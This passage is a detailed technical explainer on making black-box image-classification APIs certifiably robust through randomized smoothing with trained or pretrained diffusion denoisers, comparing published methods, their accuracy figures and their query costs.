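If the service fails this test, someone has to train a model. The provider could train a second model on noisy images and offer it alongside the ordinary one. This is technically the best solution, because the provider can use SmoothAdv or MACER for training and run the vote on its own computers. But the customer can only ask for it, and the provider may not want to maintain two models. Replacing the ordinary model would be a poor alternative, because training on noise lowers accuracy on the unaltered images that most customers send.

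The customer could also train a complete classifier and stop using the API. This makes sense for a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples, but the customer loses the accuracy and wide range of labels they were paying for.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, consider owners who will not share their models, for example because outsiders could use the details to reconstruct private training data. They distinguish retraining the whole model, which requires access to it, from placing a trained component in front of it. The customer can own that component, including its weights and gradients, and train it to turn a noisy copy back into a picture that the API recognises. The provider does not have to change anything or know about the component.

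## Training a denoiser to place in front of the API

Denoised smoothing adds a denoiser, a network that turns a noisy picture back into a clean one, to the steps of randomized smoothing. The user makes noisy copies of a picture, runs each through the denoiser, sends the results to the API and counts the labels. If h is the API's labelling function and D is the denoiser, the base classifier becomes

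f(x) = h(D(x)).

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies unchanged to the denoiser D followed by the API. The user trains only D. An illustration in the Microsoft post by Salman and colleagues shows the intended effect on six noisy copies of an elephant picture. The API alone labels two of them "elephant" and four "cup", but with a denoiser it labels four "elephant" and two "cup", so the majority vote is correct.

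### Why this differs from earlier image filters

Earlier defences such as the denoiser of Liao and colleagues tried to remove the attacker's changes from the image. They failed because an attacker who knew about the defence could look for a change that survived it.

In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the user has added. The user knows the distribution of that noise, and the attacker cannot influence it. Salman and colleagues describe this as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian denoising, a problem researchers had studied for years.

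The certificate depends on the vote shares, not on what the denoiser removes. It therefore holds even if the attacker's change passes through the denoiser intact, as it may well do, and even if the attacker has the denoiser's weights and designs the change around them. The guarantee requires both the noise and the vote. Without them, passing a picture through the denoiser once is only filtering, and attackers have already broken filters of this kind.

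Lecuyer and colleagues had already put a denoising network in front of a classifier when they proposed PixelDP. They trained the network only to reconstruct images and then adjusted the classifier, which an API customer cannot do.

### Three ways to train the denoiser

The most common objective in image denoising is the mean squared error:

L_MSE = the average over x and ε of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖².

The user adds noise ε to a clean picture x, runs the denoiser and measures how far the result is from x. This needs unlabelled pictures but no API calls.

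The stability objective instead measures whether the classifier still gives the label it gave to the clean picture:

L_Stab = the average over x and ε of −log H_c(D(x + ε)), where c = h(x).

Here H_c is the probability that the classifier gives to label c. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, except that the target is the classifier's own label for the clean image. Training changes only the denoiser.

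This objective therefore needs no labelled images either. If the classifier classifies a fox as a dog, the denoiser learns to preserve that mistake. Salman and colleagues also tried using the true labels and got about the same certified accuracy.

The third option is to train with the mean squared error first and then fine-tune with the stability objective. This takes much less compute than using the stability objective from the start. In every case the user needs a separate denoiser for each noise level.

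### Why the better-looking picture certifies worse

Salman and colleagues show an elephant picture denoised in several ways at σ = 1.0. The denoiser trained only on squared error produces a more natural result than those fine-tuned for stability, which leave strange artifacts but give higher certified accuracy.

Squared error gives every part of a picture equal weight, although some parts matter more to a classifier. Suppose one denoiser leaves an error of 0.02 in all 150,528 values of a picture, while another leaves an error of 0.2 in 1% of the values and restores the rest perfectly. Both have a total squared error of about 60. If that 1% contains the markings that distinguish two breeds of dog, the second picture may get the wrong label. The stability objective penalises such an error heavily and has little penalty for odd textures that do not affect the label.

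There is also a mismatch with the pictures that the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the noisy copy as x + σe, where e is noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the denoiser estimates this noise as ê and subtracts it, the result is

x + σe − σê = x + σ(e − ê).

Any mistake in the estimate therefore stays in the picture, multiplied by the noise level. They measured the effect on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a diffusion model trained on squared error as the denoiser. As σ increased, the denoised pictures differed more from the originals, both in ℓ2 distance and on a measure of how similar two pictures look. The classifier then has to label pictures unlike those in its training data.

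Hedayatnia and colleagues deal with this by retraining the classifier on denoised pictures that are especially hard to classify. An API customer can't retrain the classifier and can only train the denoiser to produce pictures that the classifier classifies well, which is the purpose of the stability objective.

### The missing gradient

Training a denoiser means working out how each of its weights θ affects the loss. If z = D(x + ε) is the denoised picture, the chain rule splits this into two factors for each pixel value z_j:

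∂L/∂θ = the sum over j of (∂L/∂z_j) × (∂z_j/∂θ).

The first factor describes how the loss depends on the denoised picture, and the second describes how that picture depends on the denoiser's weights. The user can compute the second factor. The first is 2(z_j − x_j) for squared error, but for the stability objective it depends on the classifier's scores, so computing it requires gradients through the provider's model.

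A provider has those gradients. A customer can either use another classifier's gradients or estimate the API's gradients from queries.

### Surrogate classifiers

A surrogate classifier is a model that the user owns and can use in place of the API during training, so training requires no API calls. The user connects the denoiser to the surrogate, trains the denoiser with the stability objective, then removes the surrogate and sends the denoised pictures to the API.

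The method depends on whether a denoiser trained for one classifier also helps another. Salman and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, as the hidden classifier and up to 14 other networks as surrogates, including several with quite different designs.

A denoiser first trained on squared error and then fine-tuned on the stability objective worked about as well with one surrogate as with 14. Denoisers trained on the stability objective from the start needed all 14 to get good results, especially at high noise levels. A likely reason is that a denoiser with no earlier training can learn to produce odd patterns that only its own surrogate recognises, while one that already restores pictures well has less opportunity to learn them during a short fine-tuning.

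The table shows average training times for DnCNN, a standard denoising network, with one classifier attached for the stability objective:

| Dataset and objective | Passes through the data | Time | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, squared error | 90 | 0.8 hours | One P100 |
| CIFAR-10, squared error then stability | 90 + 20 | 1.1 hours | One P100 |
| CIFAR-10, stability from the start | 600 | 9.8 hours | One P100 |
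| ImageNet, squared error | 5 | 8.8 hours | Four V100 |
| ImageNet, squared error then stability | 5 + 20 | 45 to 51 hours | Four V100 |

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues did not train with the stability objective from scratch because 600 passes, as on CIFAR-10, would have taken about 45 days on the same four GPUs. Even the faster method saves little computing compared with training a whole classifier on noisy images, which took Zhai and colleagues 54 hours on four GPUs. Its advantage is that it works without access to the classifier.

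### Certified accuracy with and without access

Salman and colleagues compared denoisers trained on surrogates with denoisers trained on the real classifier's gradients. The last row for each dataset shows a classifier trained on noisy images using Cohen and colleagues' method, whose results are a rough upper limit for what a denoiser could achieve.

| Dataset and method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
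|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, denoiser trained on a surrogate | 48% | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| ImageNet, denoiser trained with access | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| ImageNet, classifier trained on noise | 62% | 52% | 45% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser trained on surrogates | 45% | 20% | 15% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, denoiser trained with access | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, classifier trained on noise | 59% | 45% | 31% | 21% |

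Without a denoiser, the ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, certified only 4% of images at a radius of 0.5. A customer with no access to the model's internals could raise that to 31% by adding a denoiser. In the same setting, the denoiser also raised the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 12% to 56%, which makes it usable on such images.

On ImageNet, surrogates did almost as well as the real gradients, with full access adding only one or two points. However, the surrogates were ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which are smaller versions of the hidden ResNet-50 and were trained on the same images. A commercial model may differ much more from its surrogates. The denoisers trained with full access also received only fine-tuning, which takes less compute than full stability training. On CIFAR-10, where Salman and colleagues had enough compute for full stability training, access to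 the classifier raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 20% to 41%. Access might therefore have helped more on ImageNet too with longer training.

The surrogate results on CIFAR-10 are even weaker at larger radii. At radii of 0.75 and 1.0, the smoothed classifier labelled only 21% of unaltered pictures correctly. The 15% and 13% in the table are not much better than the 10% a classifier would get by giving every picture the same label.

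### Estimating gradients from queries

Zhang and colleagues object that surrogates assume knowledge of the hidden model that a customer may not have. They train the denoiser on the hidden classifier itself, using only its answers. Their method estimates the missing factor, the gradient of the loss with respect to the denoised picture z:

1. Choose a random direction u, a list of numbers with an ℓ2 norm of 1.
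2. Send the classifier z and z + μu, where μ is a small step, such as 0.005.
3. Compute the change in the loss, divide it by μ and multiply the result by u.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for q directions, average the results and multiply by d, the number of values in the picture.

As a formula, the estimate is

(1/q) × the sum over i of (d/μ) × [L(z + μuᵢ) − L(z)] × uᵢ.

The user then treats this list of numbers as a constant, a, and computes the gradient of a·D(x + ε) with respect to the denoiser's weights. Ordinary training software can do this because the API no longer appears in the expression.

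The average of many such estimates is close to the true gradient, but a single estimate is very inaccurate in high dimensions. Suppose the true gradient has length 1. A random direction in d dimensions typically overlaps with it by only about 1/√d, so almost all of the direction is perpendicular to the gradient. Multiplying by d corrects the average but also magnifies the perpendicular part. The typical error after averaging q directions is about √(d/q).

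A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the error in a gradient estimated from 192 queries is about √(3,072/192) = 4 times as large as the gradient. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, it is 28 times as large. Errors on different pictures partly cancel during training, but progress is slow and unreliable.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with a hidden ResNet-110, a denoiser trained with real gradients reached 30.22% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 71.80% accuracy on unaltered pictures. A denoiser trained with 192 random directions per picture reached only 5.06% and 44.81%.

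The alternative to random directions is to change one value at a time. This gives a nearly exact gradient but takes 3,072 queries for each CIFAR-10 image and far more for larger images.

### Using an autoencoder to need fewer queries

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. For CIFAR-10, the code has 192 numbers.

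They first train the autoencoder to reproduce ordinary pictures, then place it after the denoiser, so that a noisy copy passes through the denoiser, encoder, decoder and classifier in that order. They then leave the decoder unchanged and treat it as part of the hidden classifier. The input to this larger classifier is the encoder's code, which has only 192 numbers, so changing each number once takes only 192 queries. The resulting gradient trains both the denoiser and the encoder.

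The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two middle columns both use 192 queries per gradient estimate.

| Radius | Real gradients, no autoencoder | Queries, no autoencoder | Queries, autoencoder | Real gradients, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.80% | 44.81% | 72.23% | 75.97% |
| 0.25 | 51.74% | 19.16% | 54.87% | 59.12% |
| 0.5 | 30.22% | 5.06% | 35.50% | 38.50% |
| 0.75 | 11.87% | 0.30% | 16.37% | 18.18% |

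At a radius of 0.25, or 64/255, the autoencoder raises certified accuracy from 19.16% to 54.87%. With it, the query method beats the version with real gradients and no autoencoder. The autoencoder also helps when real gradients are available, so this result does not mean that estimated gradients are better than real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder acts as an extra smoothing step. Their comparison also uses a fairly weak version of the original method. Salman and colleagues report 41% at a radius of 0.5 for a denoiser trained with access to the same kind of network, though that is their best result across several settings.

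Fine-tuning worked well with surrogates but did not help here. Starting from a denoiser already trained on squared error gave 26.26% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 35.50% when training from scratch. Zhang and colleagues explain that the earlier training can leave the denoiser stuck at a poor solution. A customer who follows their advice therefore needs the longer training run.

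### Larger pictures and later denoisers

Compression becomes a problem with larger pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested a ten-class subset of ImageNet, compressing each picture from 150,528 numbers to 1,152. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy with real gradients was 68.87% without the autoencoder and 53.60% with it, so compression alone lowered it by about 15 points. Estimating each gradient with 1,152 queries lowered it further, to 43.13%.

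*DeepZero* (2023) gets better results on this subset without an autoencoder. It estimates the effect of changing a network's weights one at a time, but limits the number of queries by choosing only some of the weights at each step. With the same 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, it reached 61.80% at a radius of 0.5, only seven points below the version with real gradients. These figures are not comparable with the 31% for surrogates on ImageNet, because ten classes are much easier to tell apart than the full 1,000.

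In *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023) replaced the denoiser with a UNet. A UNet shrinks a picture in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. They also added a term to the training objective that compares the classifier's outputs on each clean picture and its denoised copy, and another that compares the outputs across the whole collection of pictures.

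On CIFAR-10 with 192 queries, their autoencoder version reached 42.90% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33.21% when they reran Zhang and colleagues' method. Without the two added terms, it reached 36.01%, so the new objective accounts for about seven of the ten points gained. The 35- and 9-point margins they advertise for CIFAR-10 are for accuracy at radius 0, not certified accuracy under attack.

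Their most surprising result is that the UNet works without an autoencoder. With random directions it gave 38.31%, compared with 5.01% for the older denoiser. Verma and colleagues credit lower variance in the gradient estimates, which they measured at about a third of the older denoiser's. Lower variance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, however. Tripling the number of queries would reduce the variance by the same factor, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, even increasing the queries from 20 to 192 raised the older denoiser's result only from 0.60% to 5.06%.

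Some other figures are also hard to explain. At a radius of 0.75, the version with an autoencoder gave 30.23% with 20 queries but only 23.21% with 192, although more queries should give better gradients. The UNet looks promising, but a customer should not plan a budget around these results.

### Estimating gradients through a paid service

All of these researchers could run the hidden classifier on their own computers, where a query costs almost nothing. A customer pays for each one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so one pass through the data takes

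192 × 50,000 = 9.6 million calls.

Zhang and colleagues trained for up to 600 passes, which would require 5.76 billion API calls. At an assumed price of one dollar per thousand calls, a single pass would cost $9,600 and the full training $5.76 million. At 100 calls per second, the full training would take almost two years. On their own graphics card, one pass took about 29 minutes, compared with about one minute with real gradients.

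Larger pictures require more queries. The ten-class ImageNet subset has 38,472 training pictures, and 1,152 queries for each would take about 44 million calls per pass. A smaller code would reduce the number of calls. When Zhang and colleagues halved the code for CIFAR-10 to 96 numbers and trained with real gradients, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell only from 38.50% to 37.09%. But even half of 5.76 billion calls is more than most customers can make.

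Commercial services also return less information than these methods need. The estimator measures how a tiny change affects the classifier's scores. If a service returns only labels, nearly every estimate is zero, because such a change almost never alters the label. If it leaves out low scores, the score the estimator needs may be missing. Verma and colleagues' objective also uses the probabilities of all classes, which image services do not usually provide.

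Rounding to whole grey levels is another obstacle. A step of 0.005 in a random direction changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.00009, or roughly a fiftieth of a grey level. When the user saves the image as an ordinary file, about one value in fifty moves by a full grey level and the rest stay the same, so the API receives a different change from the one the estimator assumes. A larger step would help with rounding but measure the slope less accurately.

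Providers also have a reason to obstruct this kind of estimation, because attackers use it too. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) studies a defence that adds randomness to the gradient estimates an outsider can obtain from scores. The defence would probably also make it harder for an honest customer to train a denoiser. A long series of nearly identical images might trigger the provider's monitoring, and the terms of service may restrict training a model with the API's outputs.

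### Choosing a method

For a service that labels everyday photographs, surrogates are the sensible choice. Suitable classifiers are freely available, training takes about two days on four graphics cards, and only testing and use require API calls. Salman and colleagues used ImageNet surrogates for their tests on four commercial services whose models they knew nothing about.

When queries are free, estimating gradients can give better results than the surrogate method, at least on small images. Verma and colleagues reran both methods on CIFAR-10 and, at a radius of 0.5, got 18.20% with the surrogate method and 33.21% with Zhang and colleagues' gradient-estimation method, which uses an autoencoder. Estimating gradients could suit a hospital that runs a supplier's sealed model on its own computers and receives full scores but not the weights.

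Medicine is also where Zhang and colleagues see the greatest difficulty with surrogates. Someone without medical expertise may not know what kind of model could reasonably substitute for a diagnostic system, and public classifiers trained on photographs may rely on quite different features from those in a scan. According to Zhang and colleagues, reconstructing the hidden model from its answers takes a very large number of queries, even for a task as simple as recognising handwritten digits.

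The objection matters less where public models exist for the same kind of picture, since the user does not need to match the hidden model's design. If no suitable surrogate exists and queries are expensive, the user can still train a denoiser on squared error alone, which requires only unlabelled pictures from the same field. In tests with access to the classifier, Salman and colleagues certified fewer images with such denoisers than with those trained for stability, but far more than with no denoiser.

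A poor choice of surrogate lowers accuracy without invalidating any certificate, so the user can compare several denoisers with relatively few API calls. To test each one, the user can add noise once to each of 500 labelled pictures, denoise them and check the API's labels, which takes 500 calls. The user should then certify a separate set of pictures, because the best denoiser on those 500 may have scored highest partly by chance.

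## Using a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser

A customer can avoid training a denoiser by downloading a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier without training either. They added only a rule for converting between two ways of describing noise.

### What a diffusion model learns

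A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. For denoised smoothing, only the training matters. The training program takes a clean picture x, picks a timestep t at random and computes

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · e,

where e is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each timestep has a fixed α_t, which falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost nothing else). This α_t has no connection with the failure probability α. The network receives x_t and t and learns to estimate e. Anyone who knows e can recover x, so the network has in effect learned to remove Gaussian noise at every strength.

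### Matching the two kinds of noise

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the picture at full strength, which gives x + σe. The diffusion model expects a picture dimmed by the factor √α_t. Multiplying the noisy copy by √α_t gives √α_t · x + √α_t · σe, which has the form used in training if √α_t · σ equals √(1 − α_t). Squaring and rearranging gives the rule

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or equivalently α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

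The user finds the timestep whose α_t is closest to this value, then processes each noisy copy as follows:

1. Multiply the copy by √α_t to get x_t.
2. Run the diffusion model once at timestep t to get ê, its estimate of the noise.
3. Compute the denoised picture, (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ê)/√α_t.
4. Send that picture to the classifier and count the label.

The same diffusion model works for any σ, so a customer can try several noise levels without training anything.

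### A worked example

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, while robustness researchers measure noise and radii with pixel values from 0 to 1. Converting a value v to 2v − 1 doubles every difference, so noise of σ = 0.25 becomes 0.5 on the model's scale. The rule then gives α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. With one common schedule, α_t reaches 0.8 just under 30% of the way through the timesteps.

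Suppose one pixel value is 0.60 and the noise adds 0.30, which makes it 0.90, or 0.80 on the model's scale. Multiplying by √0.8 ≈ 0.894 gives 0.716. The true e is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. If the model estimates 1.1, step 3 gives (0.716 − 0.447 × 1.1)/0.894 ≈ 0.25. This is 0.625 on the ordinary scale, so the error has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.025.

The radius must also be converted. If the lower bound on the leading label's vote share is 0.9016, the smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.291 ≈ 0.646 on the model's scale. Halving this gives 0.323 on the ordinary scale, the same as for any other base classifier with that bound.

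If a user forgets to double σ when looking up the timestep, α_t is about 0.94 and the model removes too little noise. This lowers accuracy but doesn't invalidate the certificates. Forgetting to halve the radius, however, makes the reported radius twice the proven one, so the certificate may be false.

### One step or many

Image generators run the diffusion model hundreds of times. Each time, the program estimates the clean picture, then mixes that estimate with the current noisy picture and some fresh noise to produce a slightly less noisy picture. This makes sharper pictures than a single step does, but the fresh noise destroys information about the original, and the model fills the gaps with plausible details.

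Carlini and colleagues found that a single denoising step left images blurry but mostly faithful to the originals, while the full denoising process produced realistic images that sometimes showed something else. Classifiers were more accurate on the blurry images, and a single step also takes hundreds of times less computation.

The problem seems to be the fresh noise rather than the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues also tested a sampling method that adds no fresh noise, and it beat the single step. At σ = 1.0, accuracy on the denoised pictures rose from 35.8% to 53.8% with one classifier and from 50.8% to 54.0% with a stronger one, whose gains were small at every noise level. The method runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, but on the user's own hardware, so it adds no API calls. Carlini and colleagues did not report certified accuracy for this method.

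### Results on ImageNet

In their main test, Carlini and colleagues paired a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier that labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. They ran the certification on 1,000 randomly chosen images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of Salman and colleagues' denoisers, which were trained with access to the classifier, and with the best result at each radius from methods that train the classifier for smoothing.

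| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model with BEiT | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Earlier trained denoiser | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Best classifier trained for smoothing | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

At a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' system of two downloaded models beats every classifier that researchers had trained for robustness. At 1.5 and 2.0, the best trained classifiers are about a point ahead, which is within sampling error, although Carlini and colleagues claim that their system leads up to 2.0. At 3.0 their system is clearly worse, by seven points according to their text but ten according to their table.

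The first row again combines several noise levels. With σ = 0.25, the system certifies 71.1% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and none at 1.0. With σ = 0.5, it certifies 67.8% and 54.3%, and correctly labels 77.1% of unaltered pictures, about six points fewer than with σ = 0.25. Many customers would find σ = 0.5 the better choice, since it certifies only three points less at the smaller radius.

Denoising on this scale needs powerful hardware. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32 on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, 10,000 noisy copies take about four hours if the figure is the time per copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time per batch.

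### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser

The rise from 33% to 71.1% reflects changes to both the denoiser and the classifier, because the earlier denoisers worked with ResNet-50, a much weaker classifier than BEiT. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) help separate the two effects by putting the same kind of ImageNet diffusion model in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and in front of CLIP, a model that labels pictures by matching them with short captions.

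| Classifier behind the diffusion model | Accuracy without smoothing | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.2% | 30.2% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 49.2% | 33.2% |
| BEiT | 88.6% | 71.1% | 54.3% |

With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the new denoiser raises certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 33% to 49.2%. Replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT adds another 22 points. The denoiser accounts for roughly two fifths of the total gain at a radius of 0.5 and about half at a radius of 1.0. These shares are approximate because Choi and colleagues tested only about 500 images.

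A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images in the usual way reached 48.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. An unmodified classifier whose inputs were first denoised by a diffusion model did just as well at that radius, but at 1.0 it reached 33.2%, compared with 37.0% for the ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

BEiT was also trained on far more images than ImageNet's standard training set contains. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of extra data by comparing two classifiers on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, the one trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7% certified accuracy, and the one pretrained on a larger dataset reached 63.0%. Salman and colleagues' denoiser had reached 41%, so most of the improvement over it did not depend on extra data.

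Part of the diffusion model's advantage as a denoiser comes from training on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and tested each with the same classifier. At σ = 0.5, accuracy on the denoised images was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

This is encouraging for API customers, because they can choose the denoiser and may already be paying for a strong classifier. But if the service is poor at the task to begin with, as in the CLIP row, the same denoiser gives them only 30%.

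### Invented content

Heavy noise can leave a picture consistent with several originals. The diffusion model then has to fill in the missing detail, and may produce an object from another class. Carlini and colleagues suspect this explains their weak results at large radii, which require heavy noise.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, call such pictures "hallucinated". In practice, they count a denoised picture as hallucinated if the classifier gives it any label other than the true one. This test is convenient but too broad, since the classifier may have mislabeled a faithful picture.

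If the invented content varies from copy to copy, the votes are split among classes and the procedure abstains. If it is always the same, the procedure can certify a wrong label, which is worse. For example, if most snowy scenes in the diffusion model's training data contain dogs, the model might turn a noisy wolf in the snow into a dog nearly every time, and the customer would get a large certified radius for "dog". *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) calls this over-confidence and names backgrounds as a likely cause. Tests on labelled pictures could reveal the error, but extra copies would not.

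Jeong and Shin retrain the diffusion model to denoise consistently when the original image is recoverable and to produce varied images when it isn't, so that unrecoverable images lead to an abstention. Their training uses the classifier's gradients. A customer without access to those gradients could try a surrogate classifier, as with trained denoisers, but would have to check that the retrained model also helps with the API's classifier.

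### Denoisers for other kinds of picture

The diffusion model in these tests was trained on ImageNet, and a customer's pictures may look quite different. Choi and colleagues therefore used DeepFloyd IF, a published text-to-image model trained on a much wider range of pictures. It works on pixels, so it can take a noisy picture directly, unlike the many text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion, that remove noise from a compressed code. Choi and colleagues used the stage that enlarges small pictures, which should tend to preserve their content, and left the text prompt empty.

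That stage takes both a noisy picture and an enlarged low-resolution version, each with its own timestep. They supplied the same noisy copy for both and set the second timestep 1.8 times too high. With CLIP at σ = 0.5, this adjustment raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 16.4% to 29.2%.

Without further training, the system certified 47.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 with ResNet-50, only two percentage points below the specialised ImageNet denoiser. At a radius of 1.0, it was six points below. A customer could already use this version with an API.

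Choi and colleagues improved the results by generating one artificial image per class and fine-tuning both the denoiser and the classifier on these images. This needs the classifier's weights but no real images. Even then, the system did poorly on specialised images. At a radius of 0.5, it certified 11.0% of satellite images, 5.8% of skin lesions and 4.3% of diseased crops. This is partly because CLIP correctly labelled fewer than half of the unaltered images in each set. A service built for one of these fields might do better.

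### Choosing the noise level for each picture

A single σ suits some images better than others, but computing a radius at each of several values of σ and keeping the largest gives invalid certificates. Researchers have found two valid ways to vary σ.

Jeong and Shin use a cascade. The user starts with the highest noise level and accepts its label if the vote share passes a threshold. Otherwise the user moves to the next lower level. The certificate has to ensure that an attacker can't make one of the earlier, noisier votes succeed with a different label. With a threshold of one half, the radius is the smaller of

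- σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the level that gave the answer and p is the label's vote share there, and
- the smallest value of σ′Φ⁻¹(1 − q) over all higher levels σ′ and rival labels, where q is the rival's share at that level.

Suppose the vote at σ = 1.0 is inconclusive, with 30% of copies classified as "dog", and 98% of copies at σ = 0.25 are classified as "cat". The value is 0.52 at σ = 1.0 and 0.51 at σ = 0.25, so the radius is the smaller of the two, 0.51. If "dog" had received 45% at σ = 1.0, the radius would be 0.13.

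The cascade uses only votes, so it works with an API, but each level it tries requires another full set of calls. It also tends to stop too early. For example, a 60% vote at σ = 1.0 ends the search with a radius of 0.25, even if σ = 0.25 would have given a unanimous vote and more than twice the radius.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, December 2025) proposes a separate network that predicts the best noise level. This network is smoothed too, by a vote over noisy copies of the input, which gives a radius within which the chosen level cannot change. A second vote at that level produces the label and a second radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the votes share the permitted failure probability.

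The first vote runs on the customer's own computer and needs no API calls, but training the network requires them because it learns from certified radii. With 100 copies at each of three noise levels, 50,000 training pictures would take 15 million calls. Sun and colleagues found that a fifth of the pictures was nearly enough, which would still take three million calls. An open classifier could replace the API here too.

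Their ImageNet results give little reason to bother. All five rows use diffusion denoising:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5, unmodified classifier | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed at 1.0, unmodified classifier | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Predicted, unmodified classifier | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
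| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Predicted, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1%, which are relative improvements of the last row over the cascade. A fixed σ of 0.5 with an unmodified classifier beats both at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. Varying the noise level helps only customers who also want some protection at a radius of 2.0, and for them the cascade looks like the better option.

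### The best published figures

The highest certified accuracies come from methods that also train the classifier. Jang and colleagues fine-tune about 1% of a classifier's weights on denoised images, leaving out those they judge to contain hallucinated content. This exclusion proved essential in the part of their training that also uses adversarial examples. Without it, accuracy on unaltered images in a CIFAR-10 test fell from 48.1% to 11.2%, barely above chance.

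In November 2024, Jang and colleagues reported certified accuracies on ImageNet of 71.9% at a radius of 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0, 45.8% at 1.5 and 39.4% at 2.0. *DiffSmooth* (2023) had already reported a higher accuracy at 1.5, 53.0%, with classifiers trained on noise. In September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed a new best on ImageNet, also by training the classifier.

None of these later systems beats the 2022 results of 71.1% and 54.3% when the classifier can't be modified. At a radius of 0.5, Jang and colleagues gained less than a percentage point by fine-tuning, although their classifier was less than a third of BEiT's size. A customer who needs guarantees only at small radii therefore loses little by having no access to the weights.

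Customers whose task has a fixed set of labels could also do without the API. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input. The method denoises the picture under each label and chooses the label that fits best. It certified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5, compared with 63.0% for a diffusion denoiser with an unmodified classifier. However, it requires a diffusion model trained on the customer's own classes, and the computation grows with the number of labels.

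All of these studies used open classifiers that the researchers ran themselves. Choi and colleagues named commercial APIs as a subject for future work in July 2024, and none of the later studies tested one. Salman and colleagues did test commercial services, but with their own, weaker denoisers, so it is unknown how much a diffusion model would improve on those results.

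## Certifying a commercial service: labels, noise level, queries and cost

*Black-box Smoothing* (2020), an early version of the paper by Salman and colleagues, reports certifying images on four commercial services: Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and Clarifai. To do the same, a customer has to decide how to turn a list of labels into one answer, how much noise to add and how many calls to pay for.

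### The 2020 experiment

Salman and colleagues drew 100 pictures at random from ImageNet's validation set and certified each on all four services, with σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies per picture. For the baseline, they sent the noisy copies to the service without a denoiser. They also tried a denoiser trained on squared error alone and three denoisers fine-tuned for stability, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 as surrogates.

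The code that Microsoft published for the experiment processes each picture as follows:

1. Send the unaltered picture once and record the first label in the reply.
2. Add noise to a copy, clip its values to the range from 0 to 1, run the denoiser and save the result as a PNG file.
3. Send the file to the service and record the first label. If the reply is empty, record "None".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough copies to run CERTIFY.
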